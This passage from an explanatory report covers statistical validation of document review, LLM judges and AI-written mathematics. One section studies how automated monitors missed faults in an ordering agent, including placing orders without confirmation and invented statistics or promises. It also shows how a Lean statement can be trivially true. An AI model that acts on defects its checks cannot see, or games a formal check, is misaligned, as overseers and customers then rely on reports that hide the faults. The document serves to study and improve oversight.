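| 200 | 0.02% | 74% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 5% |
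| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The pile's elusion rate is w times the rate inside the stratum plus (1 − w) times the rate elsewhere, where w is the stratum's share of the pile. A stratum that makes up 0.2% of the pile can therefore consist entirely of relevant documents and add only 0.2 percentage points to the pile's rate. Any stratum whose share of the pile is below the certificate's limit can be entirely misclassified without contradicting the certificate.

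The software can also miss every relevant document in a much larger group. If there are 20,000 scans and one in ten is relevant, a sample of 1,500 documents from the pile will contain about 30 scans. The pile again has 2,000 relevant documents, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is still about 5%. Even if all 30 sampled scans are irrelevant, nearly 10% of the scans could be relevant.

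### A search that found 28 more documents

Favro's order, in a patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL, concerned a missed group of this kind, although Deal Genius had used keyword searches rather than a classifier. The court had appointed Favro, a lawyer, as special master to settle disputes over documents. In March 2023, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents that its searches and reviewers had excluded. Two were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. That rate implies about 490 relevant documents among those excluded, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 1,800.

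O2COOL then asked for one more search, which combined the words "neck" and "fan" with either of two surnames. It returned 28 documents, none of which had been in the sample, and Deal Genius judged all of them relevant. O2COOL proposed a second, broader search with the same surnames, but Deal Genius refused to review the results. In July, Favro ordered Deal Genius to review them.

A properly drawn sample of 2,397 would miss all 28 documents about 89% of the time, and 28 is well within the estimate of 490, so these documents alone give little reason to question the elusion test's reliability, as Favro did. Favro also blamed the many out-of-scope emails in the pile, which were there because Deal Genius had exported two people's entire mailboxes. These emails did dilute the sample, but even if the pile had been half the size, the sample would have missed all 28 documents about 80% of the time.

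The decision was sensible because the second search returned 18 new documents, or 50 with their attachments and related emails, which a lawyer can read in an afternoon. O2COOL expected them to support its claim that the infringement was wilful. Although a low average elusion rate is a good reason not to read 600,000 more documents at random, it doesn't justify refusing an easy search for a particular group.

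### Sampling each stratum

If the lawyers suspect the scans, they can sample them separately. If every scan is relevant, they will find the problem in the first one they read, and if half are relevant, five random scans will include at least one relevant document 97% of the time. But to show that no more than 1% of the 2,000 scans are relevant, they have to read about 265, as the electricity company did with its 2,000 Welsh letters.

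The amount of review needed grows with the number of strata. Suppose the million discards came from 40 employees, with 25,000 documents each. The table shows what the reviewer could conclude about each employee's discards from different samples if they found nothing relevant.

| Documents read per employee | Documents read in total | Limit for each employee, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 26% |
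| 300 | 12,000 | 1% |
| 1,430 | 57,000 | 0.2% |

A simple random sample of 1,500 gives the last of these limits for the pile as a whole.

A small sample from every employee is usually worth the effort, because it can reveal that the software has discarded many of one person's relevant documents. Lawyers who also want an overall estimate must weight each stratum by its size, or the extra documents sampled from suspicious strata will distort the average.

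Someone has to think of a stratum before it can be sampled. The database records employee, file type and year, but 40 employees, five file types and ten years make 2,000 combinations, and sampling 300 documents from each would take more than half of the pile. Even these strata would not isolate emails that refer to a secret agreement by a nickname. O2COOL found its group because it knew two surnames. A party that wanted to hide documents could also choose a stratum that its opponent would be unlikely to name.

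The classifier's own scores can define a stratum. *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, included a random sample of 900 from the 250,000 documents with the highest scores below the cutoff, to retrain the classifier. Such a sample covers documents just below the cutoff, where relevant ones are likely to be common. It would miss scans with almost no readable text if the classifier gave them very low scores.

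### What courts require

The best-known validation protocol comes from an antitrust case about chicken. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, a federal magistrate judge's order that Grossman signed as special master, divides the documents into three groups and requires a random sample from each:

| Group | Sample |
|---|---|
| Documents the review identified as relevant | 500 |
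| Documents a human reviewer marked as irrelevant | 500 |
| Documents the software excluded from human review | 2,000 |

A lawyer who knows the case then reads all 3,000 documents without being told which group each came from or how anyone had coded it. The parties estimate the number of relevant documents in each group by multiplying the share of relevant documents in its sample by the size of the group. Recall is the estimate for the first group divided by the total for all three.

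An elusion test samples only the third group, the unread documents, so it misses relevant documents that human reviewers rejected by mistake. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by a consultant who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, uses an invented example to show how much this can matter. Reviewers marked 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and left four million unread. A sample of the unread documents implies that 80,000 of them are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Samples of the other two groups imply that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant really are, and that reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000. Recall is then 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

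In April 2025, a court chose between the two approaches in litigation over insulin prices. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that the defendant, Express Scripts, wanted to validate its classifier on a set that excluded documents its reviewers had already checked for quality. Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh was concerned that this would make the recall figures opaque and potentially unreliable, and ordered a sample from the full set, as in the chicken case. The judge accepted the company's commitment to aim for at least 70% recall.

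The chicken protocol also treats recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but under Gilbert's order that figure is not decisive. The parties also have to consider whether the missed documents are new and important or just duplicates. They may notice a missed group this way, but only if the sample includes at least one document from it. A group that makes up a small part of the unread pile may not appear in the sample at all. If a sample of 2,000 from four million unread documents contains no relevant ones, the pile could still contain about 6,000.

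The three groups sort documents by how the review treated them, not by owner or file type. Gilbert also allowed each proposed class of plaintiffs to validate its members' documents as one combined collection, not separately for each named plaintiff. The review could therefore fail completely on one plaintiff's files while the average remained good. The parties must record which named plaintiff each sampled document belongs to, so a pattern might show if the sample included enough of that plaintiff's files. They must separately disclose files that they could not open.

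### How many documents a recall estimate needs

Lawyers often describe a sample of about 2,400 documents as having "a margin of error of ±2% at 95% confidence". Grossman and Cormack object to this in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) because it suggests that the sample can measure recall, the share of relevant documents that the review found, with the same precision. The ±2% margin applies to a share of the whole sample, such as the share of documents that are relevant. Only the relevant documents in the sample count towards recall. If 1% of the collection is relevant, 2,400 random documents will include about 24 relevant ones. If the review found 80% of these, the margin of error for recall is about ±16 percentage points.

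A margin of error of five percentage points requires about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the documents are relevant, finding that many requires a random sample of about 38,500. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives this figure and concludes that rules based on random samples are too expensive in many settings. Such rules are still the preferred method where a court needs a statistical guarantee.

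*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) uses the theory of quantile estimation to develop rules for when a review can stop with such a guarantee. In a simple version, the lawyers want to be 95% confident that recall is at least 80%. They read random documents from the whole collection until they have 14 relevant ones, and keep these secret from the reviewers and the classifier. The review then runs until it has found all 14. It can stop too early only if all 14 are among the first 80% of relevant documents that it finds, which has a probability of 0.8^14, or 4.4%.

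This small sample makes the review run longer than necessary. On average it stops at a recall of about 93%, and the last relevant documents usually take the most reading to find. If the lawyers start with a sample of 100 relevant documents instead, they can stop when the review has found 87 of them, at an average recall of about 86%. Lewis and colleagues found that spending more on the sample to avoid the extra reading lowers the total cost in almost all scenarios.

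If the collection contained 10,000 relevant documents, a review with a guaranteed recall of 80% could still miss all 2,000 of the executive's scans.

### Do the missed documents contain anything new?

Researchers have also disagreed about whether lawyers should measure recall at all. Two practitioners argued in 2013 that parties should use recall and similar statistics to show that a search was reasonable. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues recount in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that Grossman and Cormack questioned how useful recall is for this purpose. Herbert Roitblat sided with the practitioners, replying that a method's performance in a laboratory may be a poor guide to how well it worked in a particular case.

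In *FOMO* (2021), Roitblat looked at missed topics rather than missed documents. A missed document matters little if the other side already has ten others that contain the same information. A topic is missed entirely only if it is rare enough not to appear in the documents found but common enough to appear in those missed. Roitblat's calculations in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) suggest that this is unusual. Even at 50% recall, the missed documents should contain a new topic in fewer than 5% of cases.

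This is a good argument against searching endlessly for the last few documents if the review misses documents more or less at random. If each relevant document has an independent 50% chance of being missed, the review will miss all five documents on a topic only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). But if all five are in the executive's scans, the software will miss them together. Overall recall can be the same in both cases, so Roitblat's result is least reassuring where one cause may have hidden a whole group of documents.

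### Validating review by language models

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of aiR with an active-learning review, in which a team of contract lawyers made the final decisions. Both reviews covered the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant documents. Of these, aiR had found 64 and the conventional review 47. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, give the results with their intervals:

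| Review | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 87.7% | 77.9% to 94.2% |
| Active learning with contract lawyers | 64.4% | 52.3% to 75.3% |

The conventional review had earlier passed an elusion test with no relevant documents in the sample, and its software had reported 100% recall, according to a passage from Redgrave's study quoted by ACEDS. Cormack and Grossman's figures explain most of the contradiction. Of the 26 relevant documents that the conventional review missed, only about two were in the pile that the software discarded. The contract lawyers had read and rejected the others, so the elusion test, which sampled only the discarded pile, could not have found them.

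Cormack and Grossman dispute that aiR is the better tool. The contract lawyers could overrule the active-learning software, but nobody could overrule aiR. If the software's decisions are final in both reviews, recall is 97.2% for active learning and 88% for aiR. If the contract lawyers' decisions are final in both, recall is 64% for active learning and 59.5% for aiR. Much of the original gap therefore reflects disagreement between the contract lawyers and the expert. The study also covers only one case and one set of confidential prompts.

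The nine documents that aiR missed correspond to about 400 in the whole collection. An expert can check the nine for a common feature, such as a sender or a format, but nine documents are too few to measure recall for any one employee or file type.

Courts have so far applied the same rules to language models as to older software. In the LinkedIn case, the plaintiffs wanted the company's validation results. In an order dated June 30, 2026, Judge Laurel Beeler (Malhotra and Lombardo, *The Scaffolding*) declined to compel LinkedIn to disclose them unless the plaintiffs first identified a specific deficiency in the documents they had received (Arnold & Porter, *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny*, 2026). The New York Law Journal commentary *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) credits the sampling and validation around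 the tool, not the tool itself, with making LinkedIn's approach defensible.

LinkedIn drew its samples from the categories into which aiR had sorted the 204,444 documents, so the samples contain no evidence about documents that the 25 search strings had already removed. If a search finds half of the relevant documents and the tool then finds 70% of those, recall for the whole process is 35%. The chicken protocol has the same limitation, because it assumes the parties have already established that the collection is complete.

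The requirement to identify a deficiency first is hardest to meet when a whole group of documents is missing, because the requesting party has never seen any of them. O2COOL could identify one because it already knew which names to look for. Parties can avoid the problem by agreeing on disclosure in advance. The podcast Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger describes a protocol for AI review under which the parties report recall and precision (the share of selected documents that are relevant), and a high elusion rate triggers further steps. The protocol specifies samples with a margin of error of two points at 95% confidence. Unless the parties apply that margin to recall itself, this means a sample of about 2,400 documents, which is too few to measure recall that closely or to find a small group that the model has missed.

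## An ordering agent whose automated check reported no failures

In document review, an experienced lawyer reads the sample. Companies that run AI agents often give this job to another language model, called an LLM judge, because it can read every conversation. This eliminates sampling error, so the result depends on whether the judge detects bad conversations and whether detecting one leads to any action.

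In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) looked at both for their company's food and drink ordering agent. They tested it for a Singapore coffee brand whose customers write in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions, and is supposed to place an order only after the customer confirms it.

In the tests, a program plays the customer for five to nine messages, in one of 34 kinds of scenario, such as a group order or a cancellation. An LLM judge then gives the conversation three pass-or-fail grades, for understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice, and personalising the service. The judge can also note a suspected bug. A separate check, called the gate, gives the official verdict that the company acts on.

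In a batch of 100 conversations, the automated check reported no failures. Human reviewers examined the same conversations, including the agent's commands to the ordering system, and confirmed 23 distinct defects. In another batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automated system had caught two, or 22%. Because there were only nine problems, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, from 6% to 55%.

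The two batches appear to overlap, because the conversations behind the nine problems have numbers that fall within the batch of 100. The paper attributes the two captures to the gate, but the gate can't have made them if it passed all 100 conversations. They more likely came from a log of low scores that the system keeps automatically.

### Why the gate missed the defects

Some defects are visible only when a reader compares several messages. In one scenario, the customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm anyway. Whether the agent's reply is safe depends on what the cart contains, so a judge that looks only at the last reply can't tell. Zhang and colleagues found that the judge did better on problems within a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language.

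Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this cause separately with a simulated customer-support desk. A program handled 100 refund requests correctly, and Mohammadi then planted single faults in copies of these runs. Four of the six types of fault, such as paying a refund without first checking that the customer was entitled to it, left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often because the text it saw was identical. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 faultless runs. It was still poor at checking the reply itself, and flagged only 18% of the runs in which the agent added an invented promise.

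The ordering agent's judge also used a rubric, or list of qualities to score, that had no category for half of the 30 recurring problems people confirmed across three batches. The missing categories were losing track of the order, breaking rules such as the one about confirmation, failing to recover when a customer changed their mind, and safety. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. Of these, 114 described a fault in the confirmation step or the cart, and the judge filed 113 of those 114 under "brand voice".

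Better categories alone would not have changed the verdict, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. All 220 conversations passed. In an earlier set of 381, the gate had reported 121 failures, all because the agent had not responded. Anyone who saw those failures could reasonably have believed the gate was working.

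The gate caught none of 23 defects, from which Zhang and colleagues calculate that its true detection rate could be as high as 14%. That upper limit is irrelevant because the gate can catch only defects that happen to break a hard-coded rule, however many conversations the company tests.

The paper concludes that the judge usually detects the defects but the rest of the system discards its notes. The system's logs are strong evidence that it discards them. The evidence that the notes are correct is weaker, because nobody compared them with human verdicts on the same conversations. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. Two people separately read a different sample of 80 test conversations without seeing the judge's output. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked 9, and together they marked 16 different conversations, or 20%. If that rate also held for the 220 conversations,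 only about a third of the judge's notes could be correct, and a gate that acted on them would fail many good conversations. The two readers may have missed some defects, so the share of correct notes could be higher.

Zhang and colleagues propose giving the judge the state of the cart before and after each message, adding the missing categories, and letting those categories trigger a failure. They have not tested these changes. Mohammadi's results suggest that giving the judge the cart state would help, at least if the judge also has instructions to check each step.

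The exact percentages would not apply to other agents. All the conversations came from a test program that over-represents complicated scenarios, where the judge is weakest. The counts are small, and they cover recurring problems in one batch but distinct defects in another. A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. Some of them may come from the same conversation, so they don't give an error rate for the batch.

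### How missed errors weaken a clean sample

The same problem affects the electricity company if its reviewer misses some of the bad letters. Sensitivity, written s, is the share of bad letters that the reviewer marks as bad. A randomly drawn letter is bad with probability p, so the reviewer finds an error in it with probability s × p. If the reviewer never marks a good letter as bad, the chance of finding no errors in n letters is

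(1 − sp)^n

If 1% of the letters are wrong and the reviewer catches 20% of the wrong ones, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 is 0.998^300, or about 55%. For a perfect reviewer it is 5%. The table shows how quickly a clean sample becomes weaker evidence as sensitivity falls.

| Sensitivity | Chance that 300 letters look clean if 1% are wrong | Clean letters needed to certify 1% | Limit after 300 clean letters |
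|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 299 | 1% |
| 80% | 9% | 373 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 22% | 598 | 2% |
| 20% | 55% | 1,497 | 5% |
| 5% | 86% | 5,990 | 20% |
| 0% | 100% | no number is enough | none |

A larger sample can make up for low sensitivity only if the sensitivity is known and above zero. The ordering agent's gate belongs in the last row for any defect its hard-coded rules don't cover.

Sensitivity also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a judge catches every defect that shows in a single message and none that span several messages. If a fifth of the defects are in single messages, its overall sensitivity is 20%, and 1,500 conversations with no flags seem to certify an error rate below 1%. If an update then doubles the number of defects that span several messages, the judge will flag the same number of conversations. Sensitivity also falls if developers pick the outputs that a judge scores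 highest, because the bad outputs that remain tend to be those whose errors the judge misses.

False alarms are easier to deal with than missed errors, because a person can check every flagged letter and clear the good ones. The formula then applies. Nobody rechecks the letters that the reviewer passed, so the missed errors stay in the archive.

### Correcting the observed error rate

If people can't check every flag, they can estimate the true error rate from the share of outputs that the judge flags, written q. They need the judge's sensitivity and its specificity, c, which is the share of good outputs that it passes. Some flags are bad outputs that the judge caught, and the others are good outputs that it flagged by mistake:

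q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Solving this for p gives

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a judge catches 80% of bad letters, passes 95% of good ones and flags 8% of the archive, the estimated error rate is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 4%, which would make 60% of the judge's flags false alarms.

The correction fails when the judge flags nothing. With q = 0 and perfect specificity, the estimate is zero whatever the sensitivity, so a judge that never detects anything produces the same estimate as a perfect one. If specificity is 95%, the estimate is −6.7%, which is impossible. The negative estimate is at least a warning that the judge's specificity has probably changed since it was measured, because a judge with 95% specificity has less than a 1% chance of flagging none of 100 good conversations.

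Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rate of zero can't put a limit on the true error rate without separate evidence from people. A measured sensitivity is one such piece of evidence. If people have established that a judge catches at least 20% of bad conversations, then 100 conversations without a flag rule out error rates above about 15%. This limit is loose but still informative, unlike the corrected estimate of zero.

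The denominator of the correction, s + c − 1, is Youden's J, the share of bad outputs that the judge flags minus the share of good outputs that it flags. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags contain no information. A second, smaller judge in Mohammadi's experiment flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also all 100 of the faultless ones, so its J was about −0.01.

The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies any mistake in the other figures. If J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the assumed specificity moves the estimated error rate by up to ten points.

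People usually estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a group of outputs that both they and the judge have classified. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build confidence intervals that account for the limited size of this set. In terms of error rates, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²c(1 − c)/g + p²s(1 − s)/b] / J²

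where n is the number of outputs that only the judge has read, and g and b are the numbers of good and bad outputs in the calibration set. The company can make n enormous at little cost, but only more human reading can shrink the other two terms. When errors are rare, the middle term, which comes from uncertainty about false alarms, is usually the larger of the two.

This makes it hard to certify a low error rate with a judge that raises false alarms. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same equation into a test. To certify that fewer than 1% of outputs are bad, the judge in the example would have to flag clearly less than 5.75% of them, but it would flag 5% even if every output were good. By the paper's formula, people would have to read more than 2,000 good outputs to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough to give a flawless archive even a 50% chance of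 passing. A careful reviewer could certify the same limit by reading 300 letters and finding no errors. The test is more useful for higher limits, such as the 25% in one of the paper's main illustrations, which uses 100 outputs labelled by people and 10,000 by a judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach does not require sensitivity or specificity. In prediction-powered inference, people read a random sample of the archive and compare their verdicts with the judge's on the same letters. The estimated error rate is

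(judge's flag rate in the archive) + (people's error rate in the sample − judge's flag rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of the archive. In a random sample of 1,000 letters, people find 4.5% bad and the judge flags 8.2%. The estimate is 8 + (4.5 − 8.2), or 4.3%. However bad the judge is, its flag rate over many such samples averages out to its rate in the archive, so the two rates cancel and leave the true error rate as people define it.

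A judge with many false alarms can still make the estimate less precise. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the error rate that people found and adds only a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rates in the archive and in the sample. If the judge is uninformative, the best fraction is close to zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, even without this refinement.

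Their formulas give the following margins for the example judge if the true error rate is 4%, the judge reads all 100,000 letters, and people read a random sample of 1,000.

| Method | Margin of error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| People's verdicts alone | ±1.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.5 points |
| PPI++ with the best fraction | ±1.0 points |

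Two of the three methods that use the judge do worse here than ignoring the judge. The best one saves some reading, but it saves less as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 1%, the same judge reduces the variance by only about 10%, so the company would gain as much by having people read about 1,100 letters instead of 1,000.

If a judge flags nothing, both of its flag rates are zero, and prediction-powered inference returns the error rate that people found. For the ordering agent, the gate would have added nothing to the human review, but it would not have hidden the defects either.

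### One calibration for two models

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, a company can measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for every new model, as long as they stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference requires a new human-labeled sample each time. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction remains valid when the proportion of good answers changes, provided that the judge's chance of a mistake depends only on whether an answer is right.

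*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) shows what can happen when that condition fails. Fiedler, who works at the job-search company Indeed, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. Two LLM judges then graded the answers, and Fiedler estimated the difference in accuracy in several ways.

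| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, with Mistral Large as judge | With Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

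With a shared calibration, the correction made a wrong answer worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. The algebra explains why. If both models have the same s and c, subtracting one corrected estimate from the other cancels everything in the numerator except the two raw rates:

corrected difference = (raw difference) / J

When J is between 0 and 1, dividing by it can enlarge the raw difference but can't reverse it. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers, and dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33. Its J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09, so Qwen and Gemma should not have shared a calibration. Separate calibrations removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size.

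Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. This would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, because J there was moderate for both models and the differences were within the margin of error. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate in mathematics, but the shared calibration put it 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other. Again, neither interval included zero.

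These are small models and two school-type subjects, so the size of the errors may not be typical. The risk still applies to any company that replaces its model and keeps the old calibration. People have to label outputs from the new model to check whether the old figures still apply, and that labeling uses up much of the saving.

### Asking the same judge ten times

Companies also try to improve a judge by asking it the same question several times and taking the majority verdict. This would work well if the judge's mistakes were independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested for independence by having seven open models decide whether answers matched a reference. Each model judged each answer ten times under three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments.

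The ten verdicts on one answer form a cluster, like the outputs from one prompt template. A judge that misgrades an answer once usually misgrades it again. On a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the intraclass correlation ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so the effective sample size, 10 / (1 + 9ρ), was between 1.07 and 1.81. As the number of verdicts grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5, even a million verdicts would give no more information than two independent ones.

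Unanimous verdicts can therefore give false confidence. Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard statistical model that estimates a judge's error rates from how often its ratings agree, without any human labels. Because the model treats the ratings as independent, it counted consistent mistakes as evidence of accuracy and underestimated the combined error rate in all 42 settings. A version that allowed for correlation did better but still underestimated the rate in 26. Mohammadi found no benefit from repetition either. A majority of three verdicts caught 84% of the planted faults, compared with 86% for a single verdict.

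The seven models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and larger models may make fewer mistakes. Asking a better judge repeatedly would still add little if it makes the same mistakes each time.

### Whether human inspectors do better

All of these corrections treat human verdicts as the truth, but human readers can miss defects. The two people who read the ordering agent's conversations agreed that eight were defective and disagreed about eight others. In seven of the disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect. The reader who marked nine conversations therefore found only slightly more than half of the defects that the pair found together, and both may have missed others.

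Studies with planted errors measure sensitivity more directly, because the researchers know where the errors are. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to review patient messages drafted by AI. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a J of 0.34. If the electricity company's reviewer had a sensitivity of 44%, a sample of 300 letters in which the reviewer found no errors would certify a limit of about 2.3%, not 1%.

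Fluent writing can make errors harder to notice. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on writing legal judgments for a Polish qualifying exam. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, but the judgments at first looked valid to the expert jury. The jury found the faults on closer reading, so this is mainly a warning about quick inspection. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on a text's length, formality and number of citations, and reported being overwhelmed by the work of checking.

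Errors also get past professionals outside experiments. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a lawyer unknowingly cited court cases that did not exist. The trial court missed the error too and relied on those cases in its order, which an appeal court later overturned. We can't tell from such incidents how often inspectors miss errors, but they suggest that it is better to give inspectors specific tasks, such as looking up every citation, than to ask them whether a document seems sound.

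*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that human labellers missed a larger share of defective items when defects were rarer. In one of its studies, individual labellers missed more than half of the defects when 10% of the items were defective, and combining more labellers' judgments did not reduce the misses. A majority vote can't help when each labeller independently misses more than half of the defects. If each of three people misses 60% of them, at least two will miss a given defect 65% of the time.

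If a letter counted as suspect whenever any one of the three reviewers flagged it, the miss rate would fall to 22%, but there would be more false alarms to check. This figure also assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent, and people may overlook the same well-disguised errors, just as an LLM judge repeats its own mistakes.

A sensitivity measured on a test with many errors is therefore probably too high for an archive in which 1% of the letters are wrong. The company could get a more realistic figure by slipping known bad letters into the reviewer's ordinary work, a few at a time. Suppose the reviewer catches 40 of 50 such letters. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the certificate has to allow for the true figure plausibly being as low as 66%. If the company splits the permitted 5% risk of error equally between the sensitivity and the sample, and the reviewer finds nothing wrong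 in 300 sampled letters, the company can certify that at most about 1.8% of the archive is wrong.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. A reviewer who catches misspelled names in letters may still miss a wrong late fee, and Mohammadi cautions that the mix of planted faults differs from the mix an agent produces by itself. Someone also has to know for certain that each planted output is wrong, which is not always possible for work such as machine-written mathematics.

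## Machine-written mathematics: outputs that inspectors cannot classify

Some proofs in research mathematics are too long, too specialised or too badly written for anyone to determine in the time available whether they are correct, so an inspector cannot classify them as right or wrong. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had produced, and nobody yet knows how many of them are right.

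The manuscripts claim results on open problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and other fields. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they fall into 372 families, each of which can include a principal result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A certificate based on a sample of the 722 would therefore cover only the published work, not everything the model writes.

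### What OpenAI and mathematicians have checked

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that the company was also publishing versions of "many of the proofs" in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. The announcement does not include a count of these proofs or a warning about errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, a figure taken from the online repository that holds the manuscripts. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 of those results have a Lean proof. Infobae adds that OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and accepts that some of the results without a Lean proof may be flawed.

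Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that one sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two derived papers used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but this is a minimum rather than an estimate, because most of the manuscripts have had no thorough independent reading.

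As of October, mathematicians had not confirmed the best-known claims, which include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings either. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

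Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. These 30 weren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for the 722. Checking a random sample would require a competent reader for every manuscript drawn, including those that interest no one.

### What a Lean check proves

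In Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, with every definition spelled out. A small program then checks that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules of logic. If the check succeeds, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and any extra assumptions the author has added. Lean can print these assumptions, which readers should look at because an author can tell Lean to accept a statement without proof.

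The check can't establish that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Take the twin prime conjecture, an unsolved problem according to which, however large a number N you choose, there is some p larger than N such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Suppose an author instead writes:

for every N there is a p such that, if p is larger than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime

This looks similar but is trivial to prove. If p = 0, then p is never larger than N, so the condition after "if" fails and the statement holds automatically. Lean would accept the proof, but the twin prime conjecture would remain open. In a real paper the mistake could be in one of dozens of definitions, where it is much harder to notice.

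Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, each with a formal proof that a machine can recheck. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs may be valid, but checking a claim of originality requires a reader who knows the literature.

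A Lean proof still makes inspection much easier. The inspector has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the paper's claim, but doesn't have to follow every step of the argument, as they would without a Lean proof. If papers with and without Lean proofs were sampled as separate strata, most of the expert reading would go to those without.

### Lower and upper bounds

Suppose inspectors draw n papers at random, find e of them wrong and can't settle u. At best all the unsettled papers are right, and at worst all are wrong, so the error rate in the sample lies between

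e/n and (e + u)/n

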